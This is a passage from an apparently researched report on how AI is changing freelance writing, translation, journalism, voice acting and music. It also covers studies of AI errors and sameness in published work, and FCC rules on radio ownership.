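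The decline has continued. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations but only 1.3 per cent of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026, down from about 1.8 per cent a year earlier.

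Of the 63 kinds of work in the study, 43 fitted a simple pattern of substitution. They lost share on Upwork if people used ChatGPT for them relatively often, and gained share if people used it for them relatively rarely. Another 14 lost share although people seldom used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share although people used it a lot.

If anything, the method is biased against finding this pattern. It divides both ChatGPT use and later Upwork posts by the same starting share of posts, so a category that happened to start unusually low would look both heavily exposed to AI and fast-growing. But the data don't show whether the clients who stopped posting writing jobs were the people asking ChatGPT for blog posts. The researchers also work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in AI creating work for freelancers.

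Between 2023 and 2025, job posts for video and animation rose by about a third relative to the marketplace as a whole. Jobs involving AI were larger than others in the same line of work but paid about the same per hour. Their fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher, and their hourly contracts ran to 41 per cent more hours, at an hourly rate only about 1.5 per cent higher.

These new jobs may not help copywriters much. The largest group of tasks in AI-related posts was building chatbots and machine-learning models, and the share of these posts involving AI-generated written content fell. Freelancers in exposed fields tried to move. Yiu and colleagues found that they bid on fewer jobs and sought more valuable contracts, but that expertise in one field made it hard to switch to another.

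The evidence that routine work is lost first is therefore fairly strong. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites further support from Teutloff and colleagues, who found that short jobs declined most in writing and translation. Radio owners likewise cut overnight and weekend shifts first, but they did so because few people were listening, whereas clients seem to have stopped buying the writing that software could do well enough.

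### Translators who correct machines

Many translators get their work through agencies. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies have stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch. They now run the text through software and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a task called post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported cuts of about half.

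A lower rate does no harm if the work goes quickly enough. This table shows what a translator would earn per hour, as a percentage of earlier hourly earnings:

| Cut in the rate | No time saved | 40% less time | 70% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 167% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 100% |

The middle column uses the time saving from Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, in which professionals did writing tasks with ChatGPT and the quality of their work also rose by 18 per cent. Čermoch would need to work more than three times as fast as before to break even. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that careful post-editing is two or three times harder than translating, because the translator has to check the machine's version against the original.

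Geoff Alan's pay for the Boise show was low per hour of airtime but decent per hour of work, because the show took only a fifth of its airtime to record. Post-editors may get the lower rate without saving nearly as much time. The agency decides in advance how much faster the work should go, and the translator bears the loss if a text turns out to be difficult.

Post-editing has not taken over everywhere. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2025 British survey in which it made up 23.5 per cent of translators' work on average, but more than half for nearly a fifth of them. In a 2022 French survey, 57 per cent refused to do it because they found it dull or badly paid. Most of the Quebec translators Bowker and Rodrigues asked about it in late 2025 said their work was moving towards post-editing.

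Growth in the number of translators in the United States slowed long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets after Google Translate launched as an app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used it more. The shortfall was about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023, according to a summary of the research published by Convoco. Most of these jobs were never created, so they would not appear in a list of layoffs.

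Since then the number of American translators has fallen too. The Financial Times found that their share of all employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, and that their typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Those figures cover only employees. Freelancers have probably fared worse, since new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

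Cheaper translation could in principle increase demand enough to keep translators busy. According to the Convoco article, revenue in the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is growth of about 10 per cent, while consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent, so spending fell in real terms unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation. People no doubt read far more translated text than they used to, but they get much of it free from machine translation.

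Surveys of translators mostly indicate that work is disappearing, although the people most affected may be the most likely to reply. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, sent a survey to 12,500 members and other authors, but only about 800 responded, Barone reports in *Society of Authors*. Of the translators who responded, 36 per cent said they had lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income, according to the European Writers' Council. A later report on the creative industries, covered by Publishers Weekly, gives the same two percentages for translators, so it does not appear to be independent confirmation.

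A Belgian survey of 114 translators found a more even result. Just over a third lost turnover in 2024, 31.6 per cent reported no change, and just under a third gained, according to The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*. About 85 per cent of them used AI. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market, with cheap translation under threat while jobs in language technology look healthy. As in radio, where engineers maintain the network that carries the recordings, there are new jobs, but not everyone who lost the old work can do them.

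### Where beginners learn

Overnight shifts gave new radio presenters a place to make mistakes. Trainee translators used to learn on simple, general texts, which clients now give to AI. Degrees that lead to certification in Quebec must include a work placement, so students need someone willing to supervise them. Of the 48 people in the Quebec survey who were able to supervise students, 13 were no longer willing because of AI, 10 were less willing and seven were more willing.

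That is a very small group, and a supervisor may refuse because business is slow. But a British translator also complained to CIOL, the professional body for linguists, that agencies don't want to train graduates and prefer people with experience. Teutloff and colleagues found that on the freelance platforms, in fields such as machine-learning programming, skilled workers gained from AI while demand for novices fell.

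Some evidence suggests that AI can help less experienced workers. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they were refusing post-editing work and that less skilled people were taking it. In that case, AI has made the trade easier to enter, though with lower pay and less to learn from the work. In customer support, AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced workers most. But higher productivity can also reduce an employer's need for more staff, so beginners who do better work with AI may still not be hired.

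Experienced people are also thinking of leaving. In the Quebec survey, 29.4 per cent of respondents said they were considering leaving because of AI. Nearly four fifths of those who gave their experience had worked for more than ten years, so the survey provides little information about people who never got started. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

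### Young workers in other exposed jobs

Beginners may be having trouble outside the media too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the other three fifths, employment of the same age group grew by about 10 per cent.

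Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the young workers' jobs disappeared.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment has been flat or rising where they use it more to assist with the work.

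The finding on pay differs from what has happened to translators, probably in large part because of the type of contract. An agency can offer a freelancer a lower rate for the next job, whereas an employer rarely cuts a salary and finds it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled. Studies therefore need to track both pay and jobs, because much of the damage to freelancers comes through lower rates, while graduates who want a staff job find fewer openings.

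Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Two findings support the AI explanation. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

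The French evidence is similar but weaker. The French Treasury reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, but considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because companies' adoption of AI remains modest. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Even a marked fall in youth hiring would reduce total employment slowly. If a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 100 who leave each year, and 40 of the recruits are young, hiring a quarter fewer young people would cut its headcount by only 1 per cent in a year.

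Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to an overview from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs. A general slump in youth hiring, unrelated to AI, should have reduced openings in those jobs as well as in the exposed ones.

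Such studies are hard to compare because they define exposure differently and measure different outcomes. Brookings explains that researchers typically give each occupation an exposure score and then check whether employment changes in line with that score, so an occupation may count as exposed even if few of its employers use AI. The French Treasury adds that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons.

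The American figures combine writers and translators with other workers exposed to AI, such as software developers and customer service staff. These figures make it more plausible that AI is reducing openings for young journalists and translators, but they do not measure that effect.

### Fewer reporters for more audiences

Newsrooms were shrinking well before they had AI. According to Fortune (2025), American newspapers employed about 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 in 2025, a fall of three quarters, most of which came before ChatGPT. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) estimates that the United States had about 40 local journalists per 100,000 people in 2002 and has 7.8 now.

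Announced journalism layoffs have become less frequent since ChatGPT appeared. The trade publication Press Gazette counted at least 3,444 job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2025, 11 per cent fewer than in 2024 and 57 per cent fewer than in 2023, although around 2,000 Canadian jobs distort the comparison with 2023 (Tobitt, 2026, *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*). The number should have risen if AI were rapidly replacing journalists, but the count leaves out vacancies that newsrooms never fill, and AI seems to have affected young workers elsewhere through unfilled vacancies. Newsrooms also have fewer people left to dismiss.

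Combining newsrooms also eliminates jobs, whether or not they use AI. Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) describes how mergers between television companies are shrinking newsrooms in Indianapolis, which had four viable ones around 2000.

AI can also lead to layoffs of journalists without doing any of their work. When The Washington Post made mass layoffs in February 2026, its executive editor, Matt Murray, cited several factors, including a steep decline in online traffic amid the rise of generative AI, according to the Pew Research Center. A reader who gets an answer from a chatbot may never open the article it came from. The newspaper then loses revenue, as radio did when advertisers moved to the internet.

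The best parallel to a presenter who serves several cities is at McClatchy, a newspaper chain, where AI can make one reporter's work fill several slots. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026), McClatchy journalists described stories that AI had repackaged, with subtle changes, for different audiences, and those at the Miami Herald filed a grievance over a tool called a "content scaling agent".

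In September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised staff at 17 publications, about 30 per cent of its workers in that union. *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) quotes an internal memo in which the company blamed subscribers' lack of interest in the local reporting it had been paying for. The union said that Tacoma, Washington, would no longer have any dedicated journalist covering city hall, the county government or local schools.

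Falling revenue could have caused the cuts, with AI helping to fill the space afterwards, or the company might have kept more reporters if it had not had a cheaper way to produce articles. The memo supports the first explanation, but management wrote it, and the company's union contracts restrict replacing staff with AI. The evidence that the remaining journalists serve more outlets is therefore mostly anecdotal, and weaker than the evidence on routine work or freelance rates.

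### Voice clones and union contracts

Voice actors and audiobook narrators are hard to count because the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups voice actors with other actors, and its employer survey leaves out the self-employed, who do much of this work. In 2024 the audiobook company Audible began a trial that let a small group of narrators clone their own voices, choose which books the clones would read, and take a share of the royalties. A year later it was offering publishers more than 100 synthetic voices that could replace human narrators.

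A narrator with a voice clone is much like Rosen's star performer. Reading a ten-hour book aloud takes at least ten hours, so a very popular narrator has to turn down work, which goes to someone else. A clone can read every book on offer. Whether the narrator gets rich or the publisher keeps the savings depends on who controls the clone and how much each use costs.

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and many broadcasters, ended its 2023 strike against the film and television studios with a contract that requires producers to get a performer's consent to a digital replica after giving a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. When a producer makes a replica with an actor it has hired and uses it for new scenes, the actor is generally paid for the days the work would have taken in person. This removes much of the saving from using a replica in place of the actor.

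In August 2024, SAG-AFTRA made an agreement on audio advertisements with Narrativ, an online marketplace for voice clones. Performers set their own price, at or above the union's minimum for such work, and advertisers need their consent for each advertisement. Without the consent requirement, a performer could compete for years with a clone that the advertiser reuses without paying again.

Video-game performers were on strike for almost a year before they ratified a contract in July 2025. The contract requires companies to get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, which prevents companies from using their voices to generate new dialogue. Pay rose immediately by just over 15 per cent, with further rises of 3 per cent a year.

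These terms protect people whose voices a company wants to copy, but they do much less for the other performers it would have hired. A publisher needs only one willing narrator to replace ten, and a generic synthetic voice may not require any identifiable person's consent. The voice doesn't have to come from a performer, as ARN showed with Thy.

Journalists' unions have sought protections against AI. In July 2026, union members at McClatchy newspapers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that bars the company from replacing staff with AI, using AI to impersonate journalists, or disciplining journalists for a chatbot's mistakes. Journalists in State College, Pennsylvania, won the right to keep their names off AI-assisted stories without penalty.

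Two months after the Idaho contract, McClatchy laid off 10 of the 22 union members at the Idaho Statesman in Boise. Bryan Clark, a columnist who lost his job, told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would go to arbitration if AI took over any of their work. It may be hard to prove that AI has done so if the company covers less of Boise or fills the space with stories from its other papers. The contract at The Sacramento Bee says that introducing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs, and Ariane Lange, a reporter there, pointed out that the word "directly" gives the company a lot of leeway.

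## Errors and sameness in AI-produced news, text and music

Critics of voice tracking complained about lost jobs and lower pay, but also that stations in different cities came to sound alike and that nobody in town was there to catch a mistake. Researchers have looked for both sameness and mistakes in AI-produced work. Most of the evidence on sameness comes from experiments, while the evidence on mistakes comes mainly from published news.

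### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Access to five ideas raised novelty scores by 8.1 per cent and usefulness scores, which roughly measured how publishable a story was, by 9 per cent. Writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained hardly anything.

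Doshi and Hauser then compared the stories using embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored the likeness of these lists by cosine similarity, which runs from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. With scores multiplied by 100, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. Those shifts equal 9 to 11 per cent of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. Writers had stayed fairly close to GPT-4's suggestions.

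A reader of two or three stories would not notice a shift of that size. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but readers as a group get a narrower choice. Station owners faced a similar dilemma when each could improve its evening show by using the same popular presenter.

The effect seems to be larger when AI writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to the collection as GPT-4 essays did.

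### Do different models give different answers?

Using different models might not solve this problem. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests, with tasks such as thinking up unusual uses for a fork and listing ten unrelated words. Individually, the models did as well as people or better. But the models' answers were much more alike than people's, even when Wenger and Kenett compared only one model from each developer. Telling the models to be more creative helped slightly. The tests call for lists instead of prose, so a shared writing style is less likely to explain the result.

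In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary requests. They put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models and collected 50 answers per question from each. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey", when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river.

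A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity between answers to different questions, but describe it only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

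| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same question, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| To the same question, whatever the ideas | Not given | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language at about the same length. Some of it remains unexplained, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. (The 61 per cent comes from a test with a setting meant to increase variety, and the figure for ordinary settings was at least as high.)

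Neither study shows how varied people's answers to these questions would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many people asked for a metaphor might also choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, and they checked their human answers against ones given in person before chatbots were common. Their comparison makes it likely that models' answers are less varied than people's, though perhaps by less than the Hivemind figures suggest.

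Newer models still give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 per cent of the models' 750 metaphors about time mentioned a river. Across 12 topics, the average similarity among answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with Jiang and colleagues' findings. Time was one of the least varied topics, however, so the river example makes the answers look more alike than they usually are.

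### Ways to restore variety

Rewording the request helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could easily be chance. Some of the apparent gain in variety may be new wording for old ideas.

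The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the tool. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) measures variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of writers use AI, both works come from AI users with probability *x*². If, for example, two AI-assisted works differ by 0.3 on average and any other pair by 0.6, the variety of the whole collection is 0.6 − 0.3*x*². It falls only to 0.58 when a quarter of writers use AI and to about 0.53 when half do, but to 0.3 when everybody does. Early users would see little harm, just as one Boise station with a San Diego presenter hardly made American radio more uniform.

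The experiment covered scientific hypotheses and very short stories, with 50 works for each combination of task and way of working. Copying the AI's answer took the least effort and raised quality most, but reduced variety most. Results were much better when AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the text. Even when everyone used AI this way, the hypotheses were more varied than those people wrote unaided, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text.

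Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the single model with five models writing in a range of personas. This increased variety in most arrangements, which seems to conflict with the finding that different models produce similar output. But the models and personas changed together, so the personas may have caused much of the increase. The researchers also simulated the spread of AI by mixing works from separate groups, whereas real writers can see what others have published and try to be different.

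These experiments give everybody the same task, unlike most local news. Two newspapers that ask AI for articles about their own school boards must supply different facts, and answers to different questions had a similarity of only about 0.11. The articles could still share a tone and a sense of what matters. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which AI moved culturally distinct ways of writing towards styles that the model represented more strongly. This resembles the complaint about chain radio, but none of these experiments compared media in different towns.

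A newspaper chain can also make towns more alike by printing the same article everywhere, much as radio chains shared playlists. Chains could do this long before AI.

### One newspaper article in eleven

The best evidence on how much AI text newspapers publish comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classed 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

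False alarms probably account for little of this. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 articles in the main collection, but it flagged roughly 17,000. Two of the researchers are from the company that makes Pangram, but separate research also found a very low rate of false alarms. The detector can't show what AI did in an article that mixes human and AI writing, and it might not detect AI that a reporter used only to find information.

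AI writing was less common at large newspapers, with 1.7 per cent of articles flagged at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Chain ownership had no consistent effect. The rate was over 15 per cent at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media but under 1 per cent at Hearst, a much bigger company. An owner's decisions about AI evidently matter more than the number of papers it owns.

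Newspapers rarely told readers when they used AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers.

They also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, in 41 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The difference is too large to be chance, but AI may not have caused all of it, because newspapers that publish unedited AI text might be careless in other ways.

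At these rates, among 1,000 typical articles, about 21 of the 52 fully AI-generated ones and 45 of the 909 human-written ones would contain false claims. Humans would still have written most of these faulty articles, but around a third would be AI-generated, even though AI generated only about a twentieth of the total. This estimate leaves out mixed articles.

The 41 per cent figure may soon be out of date, because it depends on the models newspapers were using in summer 2025 and on whether anyone edited the results. Newer models might make fewer mistakes, but editors who see fewer mistakes may also stop looking for them.

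### The summer reading list

In spring 2025 the writer Marco Buscaglia used AI to help produce a summer reading list and did not check whether the books were real. The list then passed through several companies, and no one there checked it either. Only five of the 15 recommended titles existed, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. The list credited some of the invented books to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Percival Everett.

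The list went into "Heat Index", a special section from King Features, a Hearst company that sells material to newspapers. King Features distributed it without catching the inventions. The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times ran the section, the Sun-Times in its print edition of Sunday 18 May.

Victor Lim, marketing head of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). He said it had not traditionally reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came "from a newspaper publisher" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Sun-Times had left the checking to King Features, which had evidently trusted Buscaglia.

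Readers found the mistake. Two days after publication, one posted a photograph of the page and confirmed that the list had really been printed, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The list had no byline, but Buscaglia took full responsibility. King Features then fired Buscaglia, Fortune (2025) reported.

The case resembles syndicated radio more than voice tracking, since both cities got the same page. A local editor could have spotted the problem in a few minutes with a library catalogue, without any local knowledge. Unlike the missing warning in Minot, this failure endangered nobody. It got attention because readers could easily check the titles, whereas an invented quotation from a school board member would have been much harder for them to check.

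A model that searches the web would be less likely to invent the books today. But the newspaper would still have put its name on pages that none of its staff had read, and a careless human writer could have taken advantage of that too.

### News from AI assistants

When people get their news from a chatbot, no editor sees the answer first. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test such answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

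AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 per cent of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. An answer could be right and still credit the wrong broadcaster, so the 45 per cent is not the share of answers that were false. Poor sourcing accounted for much of Gemini's especially high rate of 76 per cent.

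Broadcasters have an interest in the subject because AI assistants use their reporting and may take their audience. Broadcasters' journalists are also well placed to notice when an assistant misreports a story.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test, although the two sets of results are not directly comparable, according to the EBU report. The companies have since changed the models behind these assistants, so the percentages are a poor guide to their current accuracy and more useful for deciding which problems to test for. A newer model may contain more information but still repeat the morning's version of a story that has since changed, and it has fewer sources to compare for local news.

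### Could AI add local coverage?

A newspaper might use AI for stories it would otherwise not publish. The audit by Russell and colleagues offers two possible examples. Pangram flagged 81 per cent of the weather articles at Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for some of them. Pangram also flagged 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, compared with 8 per cent of those in English.

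The Spanish articles could benefit people who cannot easily read the English ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that bilingual newspapers rely on AI for translation and other work. They also tested how machine translation affects the detector, Pangram, and found that it usually made an article less likely to be flagged. But the audit doesn't show whether AI led newspapers to publish more in Spanish or whether they had previously paid people to write those articles. The fact check covered 200 articles, which is too few to give a useful error rate for weather or Spanish articles.

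Summaries of public meetings would be harder to get right than a forecast. Suppose a reporter can attend two of a county's ten council meetings each month, and software summarises recordings of the other eight. If one summary in ten contained a serious mistake, readers would get about seven good summaries and one bad one each month, where they used to get none, but they would not know which was bad. The reporter might take half an hour to check each summary against the recording, or four hours a month, which is still far less than attending eight meetings.

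A fair test of such a service would compare its summaries with both the recording and what an experienced reporter thought worth publishing. Counting false statements would not be enough, because a summary could report every vote correctly and miss that the council had approved, without discussion, a contract for the mayor's brother.

### Music uploaded and music heard

The amount of AI content that companies receive or publish is a poor measure of what reaches people, as music shows. Deezer, a French streaming service, scans new tracks for signs that they are entirely AI-generated, and in January 2025 it was receiving about 10,000 such tracks a day. The table combines later figures from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users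 filter content* (2026).

| Date | AI tracks received per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 1% to 3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

Stream counts also overstate how much people listen to these tracks. Wendel reports that up to 85 per cent of the streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If the same were true in 2026, real listening to fully AI-generated music would be between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments.

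Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most users will hear them only if they search for them. Its figures therefore don't prove that listeners have rejected AI music, and a service that recommended these tracks could get very different results. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to publicise the large number of AI uploads. The figures leave out songs that people made partly with AI.

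The newspaper audit likewise counted articles published, not articles read. AI writing was rarest at the biggest papers, so it probably makes up less than 9 per cent of the newspaper articles that Americans read. The share is likely to be higher in a town whose only newspaper belongs to one of the heaviest users of AI. Residents there can't avoid AI articles as easily as a Deezer subscriber can skip a song, because there may be no other coverage of the town.

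## Rules for content made without local staff, from radio to AI

When a town's only newspaper prints mostly AI articles, residents have no alternative, much like those in a town where one distant company owns every radio station. In radio, governments have limited how many stations a company may own, required local staff or local programmes, required stations to disclose certain facts to listeners, and penalised the licence holder when something went wrong. Nobody designed these rules for AI, and most of them depend on a licence that newspapers and websites don't need.

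### Ownership limits

The 1996 Act set the local caps and also required the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years. Congress later changed this to every four years. The FCC must decide whether each rule is still "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition", and repeal or modify any that no longer serves the public interest.

Lawyers have fought over that instruction ever since. When the FCC tried to loosen several rules in 2003, the Prometheus Radio Project, a community radio group, challenged the changes in court. The Third Circuit court of appeals ruled on the dispute four times between 2004 and 2019. In three of those rulings, the same two judges rejected the FCC's changes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021). They accepted that competition had grown, but thought the FCC had not properly examined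 how its changes would affect station ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC in April 2021.

Even so, the numbers in the local radio caps are still the ones Congress chose. The FCC's next review, begun in 2018, ended in December 2023 and "changed almost nothing", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC*. The FCC had counted only broadcast stations as competitors, leaving out Spotify, podcasts and satellite radio, because it reasoned that only broadcast radio reaches people with neither a subscription nor an internet connection. Radio companies sued, but in July 2025 the court let the caps stand because the FCC had given a rational explanation.

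The same ruling gave broadcasters a more lasting benefit by holding that the FCC can't use these reviews to make a rule stricter. The judges reasoned that the review ends if a rule is still necessary, and that tightening an unnecessary rule would make no sense. This conflicts with the Third Circuit's 2004 reading of the law. Under the Eighth Circuit's reading, each review can only keep or loosen a cap, and a later FCC that wanted to restore a loosened cap would need some other legal power to do so.

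In September 2025 the FCC asked for comments on whether to keep, change or repeal the caps as part of its current review, which was due in 2022. The National Association of Broadcasters (2025) wants it to abolish the local caps and judge each deal when the companies apply to transfer the licences. The association argues that fixed caps don't account for differences between markets and that no other medium faces anything similar. It also says that music groups oppose the change mainly because Congress won't make radio stations pay performers for playing their records.

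That may well explain why musicians' groups take an interest in station ownership, but it doesn't answer their argument. The musicFIRST Coalition and Future of Music Coalition (2025) say that broadcasters have never shown that they reinvested the savings from earlier mergers in local programmes. They quote Hartley Adkins, an iHeartMedia executive, who told an FCC symposium in 2019 that owning more stations "doesn't solve the problem" and that the other companies on the panel hadn't reached the existing ownership caps.

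The coalitions' other evidence is less useful for deciding where to set a cap. They describe an evening in late 2025 when an iHeartMedia station in Minneapolis repeated a few seconds of one song for almost two and a half hours. This shows what happens when nobody is listening to the output, but it happened under the caps the coalitions want to keep. A local cap limits how many stations a company owns in Minneapolis. It doesn't limit how many other cities the company can programme from the same desk, which is what voice tracking depends on.

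### The December 2026 vote

The FCC has scheduled its vote for 17 December 2026, and Keys (2026), in *FCC to eliminate radio station ownership rules in December*, expects the proposal to pass on party lines. The proposal would turn the existing caps into "baselines" that a company could exceed if it persuaded the FCC that the deal would serve the public interest. It would also remove the subcaps on AM and FM stations.

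Ending the subcaps could matter more than the new exceptions. Suppose a large city has 24 commercial FM stations. If each company can own at most five of them, there must be at least five owners. Without that subcap, a company could use its whole allowance of eight stations on FM, and three companies could own all 24 without asking for an exception.

Adkins, whose company has invested heavily in AM, predicted in 2019 that looser FM limits would draw programmes away from AM and be its "death knell". Coats (2026) reports in *FCC Sees New Ownership Rules as Potential Lifeline for AM* that the FCC, in its draft order, also predicts a shift from AM to FM. According to Keys, the National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters has warned that ending the subcaps could speed up consolidation and reduce minority ownership.

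FCC chairman Brendan Carr says that reviewing deals individually will "encourage good deals" and let the agency block bad ones (TALKERS, *FCC to Vote on Loosening Radio Ownership Caps*, 2026). The FCC has already granted Connoisseur Media and Draper Media waivers to exceed the limits. Connoisseur now wants the FCC to consider competition from big technology companies when it judges such deals (Langan, *Connoisseur to FCC on Radio Deal Criteria*, 2026). If that competition counts in favour of every merger, the baseline will do little to limit consolidation.

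Regulators reviewing each deal could in principle consider how many presenters and reporters the merged stations would keep, which was never a factor under caps. But case-by-case review also gives officials more discretion, and a company waiting for approval has a good reason not to annoy the regulator in its news coverage. Under a cap, a company can tell whether a deal is allowed by counting its stations.

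In August 2026 the FCC also voted 2–1 to end the rule that stopped a company's television stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of the national audience, despite claims that it lacked the power to do so, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*. It will now review deals that would exceed that limit individually too.

### One AI supplier and many owners

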